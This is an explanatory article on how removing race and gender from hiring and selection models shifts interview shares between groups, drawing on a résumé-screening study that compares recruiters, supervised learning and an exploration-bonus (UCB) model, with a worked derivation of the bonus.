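# Demographics-blind and demographics-aware selection models: who gains and who loses when protected attributes are removed

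## What a selection model does and what it means to blind it

A selection model is a statistical model that scores every person in a pool so that an organisation can decide whom to look at more closely. Employers use such models to pick applicants for interview, colleges to sort applications for reading, lenders to judge borrowers and tax authorities to choose returns for audit. These organisations often leave race, ethnicity and gender out of their models, sometimes because of legal pressure, sometimes because they do not hold the data, and often because it seems the obvious way to treat people equally.

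Protected attributes are characteristics that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. In the United States they include race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, although the exact list depends on the statute (*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a Stanford MS&E 125 course text). A demographics-blind model receives none of these attributes as inputs, while a demographics-aware model receives them along with everything else. Computer scientists call the blind approach "fairness through unawareness", and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that it is generally not enough. The usual reason is proxy variables, which are permitted inputs, such as a home address or school attended, that carry information about a protected attribute.

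### A score, a ranking and a fixed number of places

Selection leads to different things in different settings. In hiring, it can lead to an interview. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a Fortune 500 company that gets about 200 applications per opening and rejects 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, before any interview. In college admissions, selection can lead to a full reading of the file. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) used 13,248 applications to a selective US institution to test whether a model trained on past admissions decisions could sort applications into groups for review, which admissions offices have traditionally done with test scores.

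*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses whom to audit. The agency audits roughly one return in 200, and some of its programmes rank returns by a risk score. Selection is a burden here, so a high score is bad for the taxpayer. For the poorest taxpayers, an audit typically means that their refund is frozen until it is over.

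All three cases use the same arithmetic, which Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) set out in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*. Let x be what the model receives about one person, s(x) that person's score and q the number of places. The process ranks everyone in the pool, X, by score and selects the top q. The cut-off, t(X), is the score of the person in position q, and a person gets a place if s(x) ≥ t(X). Because the cut-off depends on everyone in the pool, each person's result depends on other people's files as well as their own.

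Only relative scores matter under this rule, so adding ten points to everyone's score would not change who is selected. Suppose four people with scores of 30, 26, 24 and 15 compete for two interviews. The employer rebuilds the model without gender, and the third person's score rises to 28 while the others stay the same. The second person now misses out, although their file and score have not changed. Removing an attribute can therefore hurt people whose scores hardly change, and when the number of places is fixed, it cannot bring in one person without leaving out another.

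Not every selection process fills a fixed number of places from a single ranked list. A lender may approve everyone below a certain risk, so the number of loans can grow. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a college fills half its seats by English scores and half by maths scores. But most interview and audit decisions have a roughly fixed number of places, and holding that number constant makes models easier to compare. Li and colleagues require every model they test to pick the same number of people each month as the firm's recruiters did.

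### Where the scores come from

Most selection models use supervised learning, which means they rank people solely by an outcome predicted from past cases. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), an article on discrimination law, distinguishes two algorithms. The "trainer" uses past cases to produce a scoring rule. The "screener" is that rule, which takes one person's characteristics and returns a prediction. People make the main choices in training: which past cases to include, which outcome to predict and which inputs to allow. The trainer then calculates the weights from the data. A police department that chooses arrests as the outcome will rank highly the recruits who are likely to make arrests, and may pass over those who would get on well with the neighbourhood.

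Records of past cases show outcomes only for the people who were selected. An employer learns how an interview turns out only for the people it interviewed, and a tax authority learns what an audit finds only for the returns it audited. This selective labels problem makes models hard to train and hard to evaluate, because a new model will pick people whose outcomes are unknown. Elzayn and colleagues got around it by using nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers whom the IRS had chosen at random. An employer would have to interview applicants at random to get data of the same quality.

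An upper confidence bound (UCB) model is designed to fill gaps in its data as it selects people. It ranks them by predicted outcome plus an exploration bonus, which is extra points for people whose characteristics make the prediction uncertain. Consider two applicants who each have a predicted 20% chance of being a successful hire. One resembles thousands of people the firm has interviewed, so the estimate is fairly solid. The other has an unusual background, and the true figure might be 5% or 40%. A supervised-learning model ranks them equally. A UCB model ranks the unusual applicant higher, and the interview yields information that improves later predictions. Li and colleagues built a UCB model for résumé screening. They expected the effect of removing a protected attribute to be hard to predict, because the attribute can enter both the predicted outcome and the bonus.

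Hiring yield, one of two recurring measures of quality, is the share of interviewed applicants whom the firm hires. It measures the firm's satisfaction with applicants, so it reflects any bias in the final hiring decision.

A model is calibrated if, within each group, people with a score of 20% have the outcome 20% of the time. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses the example of lending. If a bank's model puts a set of loan applicants at a 10% risk of default, then the Black and the white borrowers in that set should default at similar rates. Calibration is a useful but weak guarantee. A bank could score people by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank would still be turning away creditworthy people because of where they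 live.

### Three things that "blinding" can mean

An employer who announces a blind model could have done any of three rather different things.

The simplest way to blind a model is to delete the protected attribute before training, which is what "demographics-blind" usually means. The trainer never has the attribute, so the screener cannot use it either. Li and colleagues deleted race, ethnicity and gender but kept other inputs, such as geography, that may correlate with them.

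Another way to blind a model is to use the protected attribute in training but withhold it from the decision. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) examine methods of this type. Two people with identical files get the same score whatever their race, but race has still influenced the weights on the other inputs, perhaps by shifting weight away from an input that holds one group back.

Formal definitions do not always separate these two practices. Corbett-Davies and Goel define "anti-classification" as the requirement that people with the same unprotected characteristics get the same decision. This requirement applies to the screener, so a model can meet it whether its designer deleted race at the start or used race throughout training and dropped it at the end.

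The most demanding version removes the proxies as well. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers observe that in much of the debate about algorithms, people now take the removal of race and gender for granted and ask whether home zip codes should be removed too. It is hard to decide which proxies to remove, because several weak ones together can reveal a protected attribute. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to identify anyone's gender. A browsing history contains many such hints, and together they can identify it fairly well. Sometimes a single input is enough to make a partly accurate prediction. In a simulated hiring example in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan deleted gender and left years of experience as the only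 input, which still predicted gender with 66% accuracy. Experience is also what an employer most wants to know about, so a designer who removes everything that correlates with a protected attribute may have little left to predict with.

Some writers also use "blind" to describe a result. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, defines a race-blind classifier as one whose outcomes do not differ by race, and distinguishes this "immunity" from merely omitting the variable. None of the three practices guarantees this result.

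American discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule produces substantially different results across groups, such as a diploma requirement that few Black employees can meet. Removing race from a model's inputs prevents the most direct form of disparate treatment, but the model can still produce disparate impact.

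The IRS does not collect data on taxpayers' race, and it says it does not consider where they live, which is an obvious proxy for race. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that it still audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, they trace much of the gap to a policy of prioritizing overclaimed credits over other kinds of underpaid tax. That policy is a choice about which outcome to predict, and removing race from the inputs does not change it.

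### Compared with what?

A claim that blinding helped or hurt a group is incomplete without a baseline. The baseline could be the aware version of the same model, the human decisions the model would replace, or the make-up of the applicant pool.

In the hiring data of Li and colleagues, the blind UCB model can accurately be described as worse, better or roughly neutral for Black and Hispanic applicants, depending on the comparison. It would have given them 14% of interviews. The aware UCB model would have given them 24%, so blinding lowered their share by ten percentage points. The firm's recruiters had given them just over 9%, so replacing the recruiters with the blind model would have raised their share noticeably. They made up 13% of applicants, so their share under the blind model was about proportionate.

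The aware model is the right comparison for measuring the effect of blinding itself, because it differs from the blind model only in using the attribute. Comparing a blind model with recruiters combines the effect of replacing people with a model and the effect of removing the attribute. An employer may still care most about that comparison if an aware model was never an option. The applicant pool is the least precise of the three baselines, because groups can differ in the outcome that the model predicts, for reasons that may themselves be unjust, and because the pool depends on who thought it worth applying.

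Blinding a selection model can, in principle, reduce unequal outcomes, leave them as they were, or shift them to other people. If the aware model uses the attribute to score a group lower, removing it may help that group. If proxies carry the same information, the model can rebuild what it lost and the ranking barely changes. If the attribute was raising a group's scores, removing it moves places from that group to other applicants. This third outcome occurred in Reid and O'Callaghan's simulation. Women were about 34% of the applicants and 27% of those the aware model selected, and their share fell to 17% when gender was removed.

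Many people seem to support blinding because of the results they assume it will have. In randomised studies of tools that estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial, Nyarko and colleagues found that members of the public, computer scientists and lawyers tended to prefer blind algorithms. Support for using race and gender rose substantially among people who had read a short passage on how blinding could lead to more detention of Black and female defendants.

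Early tests on real data did not show that removing a protected attribute reliably reduces disparities. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) compares disparities with and without the protected attribute in four policy settings. Removing it reduced disparities somewhat in education crowdfunding and in predicting student outcomes, but did not eliminate them. Disparities did not change in housing safety. In a programme for inmates' mental health, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average.

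## A résumé-screening algorithm that rewards uncertainty

The company that Li and colleagues studied hires data scientists, financial analysts and business analysts. It received 258,527 applications between 2016 and April 2019. The researchers excluded campus recruiting, temporary jobs, duplicates and cancelled postings, which left 88,666 applications. All the jobs required a bachelor's degree, and about two-thirds of the applicants also had an advanced degree. The applicants were 58% Asian, 29% White, 9% Black and 4% Hispanic, and about two-thirds were men.

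Recruiters decided whom to interview without meeting the applicants. The firm's software turned each application into a standard set of fields, so recruiters generally did not see a cover letter or even the layout of the résumé. About 5% of applicants got an interview, and the firm hired about one in ten of those. Interviews take skilled employees away from other work, so the firm had good reason to want a better way of choosing whom to interview.

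Li and colleagues coded each application as 106 inputs, which cover degrees, majors, the rank and region of the applicant's school, previous jobs, referrals and the type of post. In the demographics-aware models, the inputs also include race, ethnicity and gender. The researchers trained their models on past applicants, as an employer would have to, using the 2,617 people whom the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The models then selected from the 39,947 applications that arrived from January 2018 to April 2019.

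The models predict whether the firm would hire someone if it interviewed them. Some vendors instead predict whether the recruiter will choose to interview the applicant, and others count everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. Either shortcut lets a vendor train on all applicants, but it treats the recruiter's judgement as a fact about the applicant.

### Ranking by predicted hiring

The supervised-learning model is a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The LASSO penalty discourages large weights during training, so inputs that add little to the prediction get a weight of zero. This keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset.

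The dataset is small. The firm hired only about 9% of interviewees in the training period, so a model could be about 91% accurate by predicting that nobody would be hired. To prevent this, the researchers trained on equal numbers of people who were hired and not hired, which left a few hundred in each group. Given one interviewee whom the firm hired and one whom it did not, the finished model ranks the hired person higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

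The model then scores the 2018–19 applications in rounds of 100. After each round, the researchers add the outcomes of the people it selected to the training data and refit it. Many firms train a model once and don't update it, so this is a fairly favorable version of supervised learning. But the model never selects anyone in order to learn from the outcome. If it gives low scores to people with a certain background, it selects few of them and gets little data on their outcomes, so a mistaken low score can last a long time.

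### Adding a bonus for unfamiliar applicants

Computer scientists study this difficulty as a "bandit problem", named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may miss a better one. In a contextual bandit problem, the gambler also sees some information about each machine before choosing, as a recruiter sees a résumé.

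The UCB model begins with the same predictions as the supervised-learning model and adds a bonus:

score = predicted hiring + 1.96 × B

B = √((x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the applicant's list of inputs and x̄ is the average list, so x − x̄ measures how far the applicant is from average on each input. V measures how much the inputs vary among people in the training data. It is the sum of the tables (xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)′, each formed by multiplying one person's deviation from the average by itself. Multiplying by the inverse of V, written V⁻¹, works like dividing by that variation. The prime mark turns a column of numbers into a row, so the whole product is a single number. The multiplier 1.96 sets the weight on exploration and comes from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval.

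A model with one input shows why rare characteristics earn a larger B. Suppose the input is whether someone studied theatre, and 20 of the 2,000 people in the training data did. With theatre graduates coded as 1 and everyone else as 0, x̄ is 0.01 and V is 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 19.8. A theatre graduate's B is 0.99 ÷ √19.8, or about 0.22, while everyone else's is about 0.002. If the firm interviews 60 more theatre graduates, B for the next one falls to about 0.11. It falls by the same amount whether the firm hires all 60 or none, because B depends only on how many such people are in the data. Whether they are hired affects the predicted-hiring part of the score instead.

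With 106 inputs, V also captures how characteristics occur together, so an unusual combination of common traits can raise B. White and Asian applicants with uncommon careers therefore earn bonuses too. On average, Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses than others, but even a small difference can matter a lot when fewer than 6% of applicants get an interview.

The method comes from Li, Lu and Zhou's *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2017). They measured learning by "regret", the total shortfall compared with always making the best choice, and proved that regret under their algorithm grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof does not strictly cover the hiring model, because it uses an exploration weight that grows with the number of inputs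 and rounds, while the hiring study fixes that weight at 1.96. The proof also assumes that the algorithm sees the outcome of every choice it makes.

### Who would have been interviewed

The table gives the make-up of the 2018–19 applicants and of the people each method selected, according to Li and colleagues.

| | Applicants | Recruiters | Supervised learning | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
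| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Black | 8.9% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 15.6% |
| Hispanic | 4.4% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| Black and Hispanic together | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated hiring yield | | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Supervised learning would have more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews, while the UCB model would have more than doubled it. Both models had race and ethnicity as inputs, so the effect on these applicants depended on how the model used that information, not on access alone. Women gained from both models.

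The UCB model's extra interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants came almost entirely from Asian applicants. White applicants kept about the share that recruiters had given them, while the Asian share fell by 14 percentage points, to well below the Asian share of the pool. When most applicants are Asian, being Asian is the most common trait, so it lowers an applicant's bonus for uncertainty.

The hiring yields suggest that both models were much better than recruiters at finding people the firm would hire. The UCB model's yield was five points below the supervised learning model's, perhaps because it selected some weaker candidates for early interviews in order to learn. The researchers tracked yield over the 16 months and found no statistically significant gap between the two models, whose estimated yields were almost identical by the end.

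### Three checks on quality

The models' yields are all estimates, because many of the people they picked never had an interview. Li and colleagues approached this selective labels problem in three ways.

The researchers first looked only at the 2,275 people whom the firm interviewed in the test period. Recruiters had approved all of them, so to estimate whom recruiters liked most, the researchers trained another model to predict recruiters' choices and used its output as an implied recruiter score. People with high implied scores were slightly less likely than others to be hired. The researchers then compared the top half under each ranking. The firm hired 6% of those who made only the recruiters' top half and 17% of those who made only the UCB model's. The difference between the two algorithms was small and favoured UCB, by 11% to 8%. This check uses real outcomes, but it may be unfair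 to recruiters, because their main skill may be weeding out hopeless candidates, who are missing from the comparison.

The second check covers the whole applicant pool and produced the yields in the table. It uses the interviewees whom a model would also have picked and gives more weight to those whom recruiters were unlikely to choose. An interviewee who had a 5% chance of being chosen represents 20 similar applicants, and one who had a 50% chance represents two. The model's estimated yield is the weighted share of these interviewees whom the firm hired.

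Reweighting requires that every type of person the model picks had some chance of an interview, which the researchers confirmed. It also requires that recruiters did not pick out better candidates using information the model lacks, which is harder to confirm. For instance, a recruiter could see that someone went to the University of Michigan rather than the University of Wisconsin, while the model had only broad categories of school. If recruiters used such details well, the applicants they rejected were worse than they look in the data, and the models' estimated yields are too high.

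The third check addresses that worry. The firm assigned applications to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. The applicants whom lenient recruiters passed did about as well as those whom strict recruiters passed, or very slightly better. If recruiters were good at spotting things the data leave out, the strict recruiters' picks should have done better.

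Random assignment also identifies marginal applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. This comparison assumes that lenient and strict recruiters rank people in broadly the same order, and models of their choices agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69. The firm hired 8.5% of marginal applicants with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low scores. For supervised learning, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. The researchers treat these gaps as evidence that following either model at the margin would raise yield, but neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero. The demographic difference was clearer, with Black and Hispanic applicants making up 14% of marginal applicants with low supervised-learning scores and only 4% of those with high ones.

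Together, the checks are good evidence that both algorithms would find more hires than the recruiters did. The comparison between the UCB model and supervised learning is less certain, because their order changes between the first check and the second.

### Limits of a simulation at one firm

The researchers tested these models by replaying old applications, so the models did not affect who got an interview. The researchers could add an outcome to the training data only if the model picked someone the firm had interviewed.

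The paper illustrates the problem with theatre majors. Suppose the UCB model picks 50 of them, but recruiters had interviewed only five. The simulation learns from those five outcomes, whereas a live system would learn from all 50. Even if the five are typical, the bonus for theatre majors stays high for too long, and the model keeps picking them. If recruiters chose the best five, the model's predictions are also too optimistic. Both errors favour people with rare characteristics, so a live UCB model might have moved away from 24.3% sooner. The leniency results offer some reassurance about the second error but don't address the first.

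"Quality" here means that the firm made an offer and the applicant accepted, so a model that predicts it also learns any bias in the firm's decisions. Li and colleagues accept this and say they are testing whether algorithms can improve the firm's decisions by its own standard. They got similar results when they predicted offers alone, which removes the applicant's decision. Black and Hispanic applicants then received under 2% of interviews from supervised learning and about 15% from UCB.

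Evidence on job performance is limited. The researchers had usable ratings for 180 workers and promotion records for 233. Workers with high implied recruiter scores were less likely to get a top rating. Those with high UCB scores were more likely to be promoted, but their ratings were not clearly better. Because the sample is small and includes only workers who had passed the firm's interviews, these results are mainly evidence against the idea that recruiters were accepting fewer hires to get stronger performers.

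The results also depend on the applicant pool, since a firm with many Black applicants and few Asian ones would give its uncertainty bonuses to different people. Applicants also usually face more than one employer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani and Bana, 2026) examined 4 million real applications screened by a single vendor's algorithms. Of the applications from Black applicants, 26% went to positions where the algorithm's recommendations had an adverse impact on Black applicants by US employment standards. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all ten, more than chance would produce. A firm that explores could give these people an opportunity. But if every employer adopted the same exploring model, they would compete for the same overlooked candidates, and Li and colleagues expect each would gain less.

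### Is it fair to favour the less familiar applicant?

When two applicants have the same predicted chance of being hired, the UCB model favours the less familiar one. The other loses out because the firm has already interviewed many similar people.

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) proposes a definition of fairness under which an algorithm may give one person a better chance than another only if that person's true expected outcome is higher. With high probability, this must hold in every round, including the early ones when the algorithm has little data. A UCB model breaks the rule by design because it rewards uncertainty. Supervised learning can break it too, because it ranks people on small differences in prediction that may be pure error.

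Following the rule slows learning. Joseph and colleagues built an algorithm that puts a confidence interval around each option and treats any two options as tied if their intervals overlap. If A overlaps with B and B with C, all three are tied, even when A is clearly better than C. The algorithm then chooses among the tied options at random. With k groups of applicants, it needs on the order of k³ rounds to do appreciably better than chance, while an ordinary UCB algorithm needs on the order of k. For ten groups, that is roughly 1,000 rounds instead of 10, ignoring constants. They proved that no fair algorithm can do better in general, and that for some kinds of prediction rule the delay grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An employer with a few hundred hires to learn from would spend years interviewing more or less at random.

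Refusing to explore may also be unfair. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, modelled unprejudiced employers choosing among equally skilled groups. Employers start with little data, so they sometimes underestimate the smaller group by chance. They then hire almost nobody from it and never find out that they were wrong. This error tends to correct itself when groups are of equal size, but it can last indefinitely when one is smaller, with employers' losses growing in proportion to the number of hires. Komiyama and Noda found that a temporary UCB-based subsidy fixes this and can end once employers have enough data. Their conclusion depends on the groups really being equally skilled. If the low estimate is accurate, exploration mainly confirms it, and the people passed over in the meantime are worse off.

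The bonus is temporary too, since it shrinks as evidence arrives. This is the usual defence of it, but it only partly meets the objection. In a follow-up paper, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) accept that unfair choices become a vanishing fraction of the total but point out that the number of people affected can still be large. If an algorithm wrongly denies interviews to 10 people in its first 100 rounds and 100 people in its first 10,000, the rate has fallen from 10% to 1%, but ten times as many people have missed an interview.

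The firm's data did not show the bonus fading either. The Black and Hispanic share of the UCB model's choices did not fall noticeably over the 16 months. These applicants may have done well enough for the model's predictions about them to hold up, or the simulation may have supplied too few outcomes for the model to learn much. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either algorithm learned over the period, so they turned to invented outcomes.

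### When a group's hiring prospects change

In these simulations, the researchers used real applicants but simulated whether the firm would hire them. One group's hiring rate started 2018 at its true average and rose steadily until the firm would hire every new applicant from that group at the end of the year. The other groups' rates stayed the same. Because every applicant had a simulated outcome, the models could learn from everyone they picked. At several points during the year, the researchers had each model score the same applicants, those who applied from January to April 2019, so any change in the scores came from what the model had learned.

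When Black applicants were the improving group, the UCB model shifted towards them much faster than supervised learning. At first, the bonus led it to select more Black applicants than its predictions alone would justify. As those it selected succeeded, its predictions for Black applicants rose. For a while it then selected fewer of them than its predictions alone implied, because applicants from other groups were still receiving bonuses. By the end of the year the bonuses had shrunk, and it selected Black applicants almost exclusively. Supervised learning eventually made the same shift, but it initially selected so few Black applicants that it had little data from which to detect their improvement. The pattern for Hispanic applicants was similar, with a smaller gap between the models.

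For White and Asian applicants, the advantage of exploring largely disappeared. Supervised learning already selected many of them, and its predictions for them rose quickly as they improved. The UCB model's predictions also rose quickly, but it was slow to select more of these applicants because it kept reserving some interviews for groups it had little data on.

The researchers also simulated falling hiring prospects. When the prospects of Black or Hispanic applicants fell, the UCB model's predictions for them dropped very fast and their share of interviews declined. A fixed quota would have prevented that decline in interviews. The model kept selecting a few of these applicants because they were still rare in the data. When White or Asian applicants' prospects fell, both models reduced their selection of them at about the same rate.

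## How removing race and gender redistributes the exploration bonus

Li and colleagues built the blind UCB model by removing race, ethnicity and gender from both the predicted chance of being hired and the exploration bonus, then refitting the model. It selects the same number of applicants for interview as the aware model, so any places one group gains must come from other groups.

The table sets the two models beside the 2018–19 applicant pool and the recruiters' choices.

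| | Applicants | Recruiters | Aware UCB | Blind UCB | Blind minus aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 42.6% | 63.3% | +20.7 points |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 33.0% | 22.6% | −10.4 points |
| Black | 8.9% | 4.9% | 15.6% | 9.0% | −6.6 points |
| Hispanic | 4.4% | 4.5% | 8.7% | 5.1% | −3.6 points |

The firm interviewed 2,275 people in this period, so Asian applicants' gain amounts to about 470 interviews. White applicants lost roughly half of these, and Black and Hispanic applicants lost the other half. Black and Hispanic applicants lost about two-fifths of the interviews they had under the aware model, while White applicants lost just under a third of theirs.

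Removing race and gender reduced the combined Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants by almost exactly as much as the White share. In their introduction, Li and colleagues describe the main difference between the two models as more Asian and fewer White applicants, which leaves out the Black and Hispanic decline.

### Who gained depends on the baseline, but not for everyone

For Asian and White applicants, the choice of baseline hardly matters. The Asian share is higher under the blind model than under the aware model, under the recruiters or in the applicant pool. The White share under the blind model is lower than in all three.

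Whether Black and Hispanic applicants gain or lose depends on the baseline, as it did for their combined share. The two groups differ mainly in the comparison with the recruiters. The blind model nearly doubled the Black share but raised the Hispanic share only slightly. It also selected more women than the recruiters did.

An employer might instead be replacing an ordinary supervised-learning model. The demographics-aware version of that model gave 1.5% of interviews to Black applicants and 40.2% to White applicants. Compared with that version, the blind UCB model looks like a large gain for Black applicants and a very large loss for White applicants.

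US employment guidelines suggest yet another comparison, the four-fifths rule. It requires the selection rate for an under-represented group to be at least 80% of the rate for the over-represented group, as Emelianov, Gast and colleagues explain in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (2021). Dividing each group's share of interviews by its share of applicants gives the relative rates at this firm. All three methods fail the test, each for a different group:

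- The recruiters selected Black applicants at 46% of the rate for White applicants.
- The aware UCB model selected Asian applicants at 37% of the rate for Hispanic applicants.
- The blind UCB model selected White applicants at 68% of the rate for Hispanic applicants, and 73% of the rate for Asian applicants.

So an employer who blinded the model in order to treat everyone alike could still end up with substantially unequal selection rates.

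### A small fall in hiring yield

Blinding lowered the estimated hiring yield slightly from the aware model's 27%. Both models stayed far ahead of the recruiters' 10%.

Li and colleagues think two effects partly cancelled out. The blind model's predictions were worse because it had less information. But blinding also moved exploration towards Asian applicants, who tended to have higher hiring rates in the firm's data. The second effect fits the firm's records, in which Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applications over the whole period but under 5% of hires.

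If this is right, the small fall in yield doesn't reliably show how much race and gender helped the predictions. At a firm where the group gaining places had a lower hiring rate, both effects would lower the yield, so blinding could reduce it more. If the firm studied was biased against Black or Hispanic interviewees when hiring, that would also make the shift towards Asian applicants look better than it was.

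Li and colleagues report results for only one blind model, the UCB one, so their results don't show how much of the ten-point fall in the Black and Hispanic share came from smaller exploration bonuses and how much from different predictions. A blind supervised-learning model would show the effect of blinding on predictions alone, because it has no exploration bonus.

### What a protected attribute adds to the bonus

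The effect on the bonus can be derived from Li and colleagues' definition of B, which measures how unusual an applicant's inputs are compared with the training data. Their paper does not include the derivation below.

In the simplest case, there is one protected attribute, g, which is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. An ordinary linear regression, fitted to the training data, predicts g from all the other inputs. Each applicant's residual, e, is their actual value of g minus the predicted value. A large residual means that the applicant's other inputs are a misleading guide to their group. RSS is the sum of e² over everyone in the training data.

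Now replace g with e in the list of inputs. This does not change B for anyone, because e is just g minus a weighted sum of inputs that are already in the list. (In the same way, redrawing the grid on a map does not change the distance between two towns.) But e has a convenient property: it is uncorrelated with every other input in the training data. The table of variation, V, therefore has zeros wherever e meets another input, and its inverse splits into two separate pieces. One piece gives the B² of a model that never had g. The other is e² divided by RSS:

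B²(aware) = B²(blind) + e² ÷ RSS

Blinding removes the last term. This term is a square divided by a sum of squares, so it can never be negative. Over the whole training set, the terms add up to 1, because RSS is the sum of all the e² values. Every protected attribute therefore adds the same total to the training set, however common or rare the group is, but how that total is divided among people varies.

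Suppose first that group membership is unrelated to anything else in the file. If the group makes up 5% of the training data, the regression predicts 0.05 for everyone. Members have a residual of 0.95 and everyone else −0.05. The group therefore accounts for 95% of the sum of squared residuals. In general, a group that makes up a share p of the data accounts for 1 − p of the sum.

### Two applicants who change places

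In a training set of 1,000 people, 50 of whom belong to the group, RSS is 50 × 0.95² + 950 × 0.05², or 47.5. The group input adds 0.95² ÷ 47.5, or 0.019, to a member's B² and about 0.00005 to anyone else's.

Two applicants have the same predicted chance of being hired. Applicant A belongs to the rare group and has a fairly ordinary file, with a blind B² of 0.010. Applicant C belongs to the common group and has unusual schooling, with a blind B² of 0.020. The bonus is 1.96 × B.

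| | B², aware | Bonus, aware | B², blind | Bonus, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rare group, ordinary file) | 0.029 | 0.334 | 0.010 | 0.196 |
| C (common group, unusual schooling) | 0.020 | 0.278 | 0.020 | 0.277 |

The aware model ranks A first and the blind model ranks C first. If only one interview is left, blinding therefore moves it from A to C. This happens because A's bonus drops by 0.138, while C's hardly changes.

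In this example, blinding doesn't change the prediction, so the swap comes entirely from the bonus. A real model's predictions would change too, which could add to the swap or undo it.

Group membership is also rarely unrelated to everything else in a file. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people held a certain scholarship, that 40 of them belonged to the group, and that the group's other 10 members did not hold it. The scholarship is now a good proxy, and the total of 1 is split very differently:

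- Each of the 40 members with the scholarship gets about 0.002 from the group input, instead of 0.019.
- Each of the 10 members without the scholarship gets 0.055.
- Each of the 10 outsiders with the scholarship gets 0.036.

Blinding this model would barely affect the 40 typical members, who would keep the bonus for holding the scholarship, which is exactly as rare as belonging to the group. People whose group does not match the rest of their file lose the most, including some who are not in the group. A good proxy therefore protects many members of a rare group from losing their exploration bonus, but members without the proxy lose more than they would if no proxy existed.

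### Why Asian applicants gained

Li and colleagues attribute Asian applicants' gain to the exploration bonus. Being Asian was a very common characteristic, and once the model no longer had data on race, these applicants' less common work and educational backgrounds made them look more distinctive.

This is right about the ranking, but it could mislead readers about how the bonus works. A common characteristic adds almost nothing to B² and subtracts nothing. An Asian applicant with an unusual career already earned points for that career in the aware model, as applicant C did. Blinding helped the Asian applicant by taking points away from competitors in rarer groups.

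A rough calculation shows how many points each group could lose. Assuming that race has four groups and is unrelated to the other inputs, the race inputs together add (1/p − 1) ÷ n to a person's B², where n is the number of people in the training set and p is the share of them who belong to that person's group. The models learn from interviewees, so the recruiters' 2018–19 choices are a reasonable guide to p for each group.

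| | Share of interviewees | Added to B² by the race inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 56.8% | 0.8 ÷ n |
| White | 33.8% | 2.0 ÷ n |
| Black | 4.9% | 19 ÷ n |
| Hispanic | 4.5% | 21 ÷ n |

For comparison, the model's 106 inputs together add up, by the same logic, to about 100 over the training set, or roughly 100 ÷ n per person. On these assumptions, the aware model gives Black and Hispanic applicants bonuses about 9% or 10% larger than those of Asian applicants. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that these applicants' bonuses were slightly larger on average.

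The absolute size of the difference depends on how many people the bonus calculation uses. A Black applicant's advantage over a similar Asian applicant would be about three percentage points of predicted hiring if the calculation used all 2,617 interviewees from the training period, and about eight if it used only the few hundred people in the balanced training sample. Either advantage could easily change who makes the top 6%.

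The White applicants' loss is harder to explain this way. They were less common than Asian applicants and so lost more bonus, but the difference was less than 1% of the total, which seems too small to remove almost a third of their interviews. Changed predictions are the more likely cause. Li and colleagues found, for instance, that blinding raised the relative reward Asian applicants received for attending a top school. The bonus is a much better explanation for what happened to Black and Hispanic applicants, though changed predictions may have contributed there too. A blind supervised-learning model would have tested both claims directly.

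Removing gender should have changed the bonus even less. Women were about a third of interviewees, so by the same calculation the gender input added about 1.9 ÷ n to a woman's B² and 0.5 ÷ n to a man's. Removing an attribute substantially lowers the exploration bonus only for members of quite rare groups.

### Did anyone's bonus actually rise?

Li and colleagues report that blinding decreased the bonuses of Black and Hispanic applicants and increased those of Asian applicants. The algebra predicts the decreases, but bonuses cannot literally increase if both models have the same training data, because removing an input can only lower B² or leave it unchanged.

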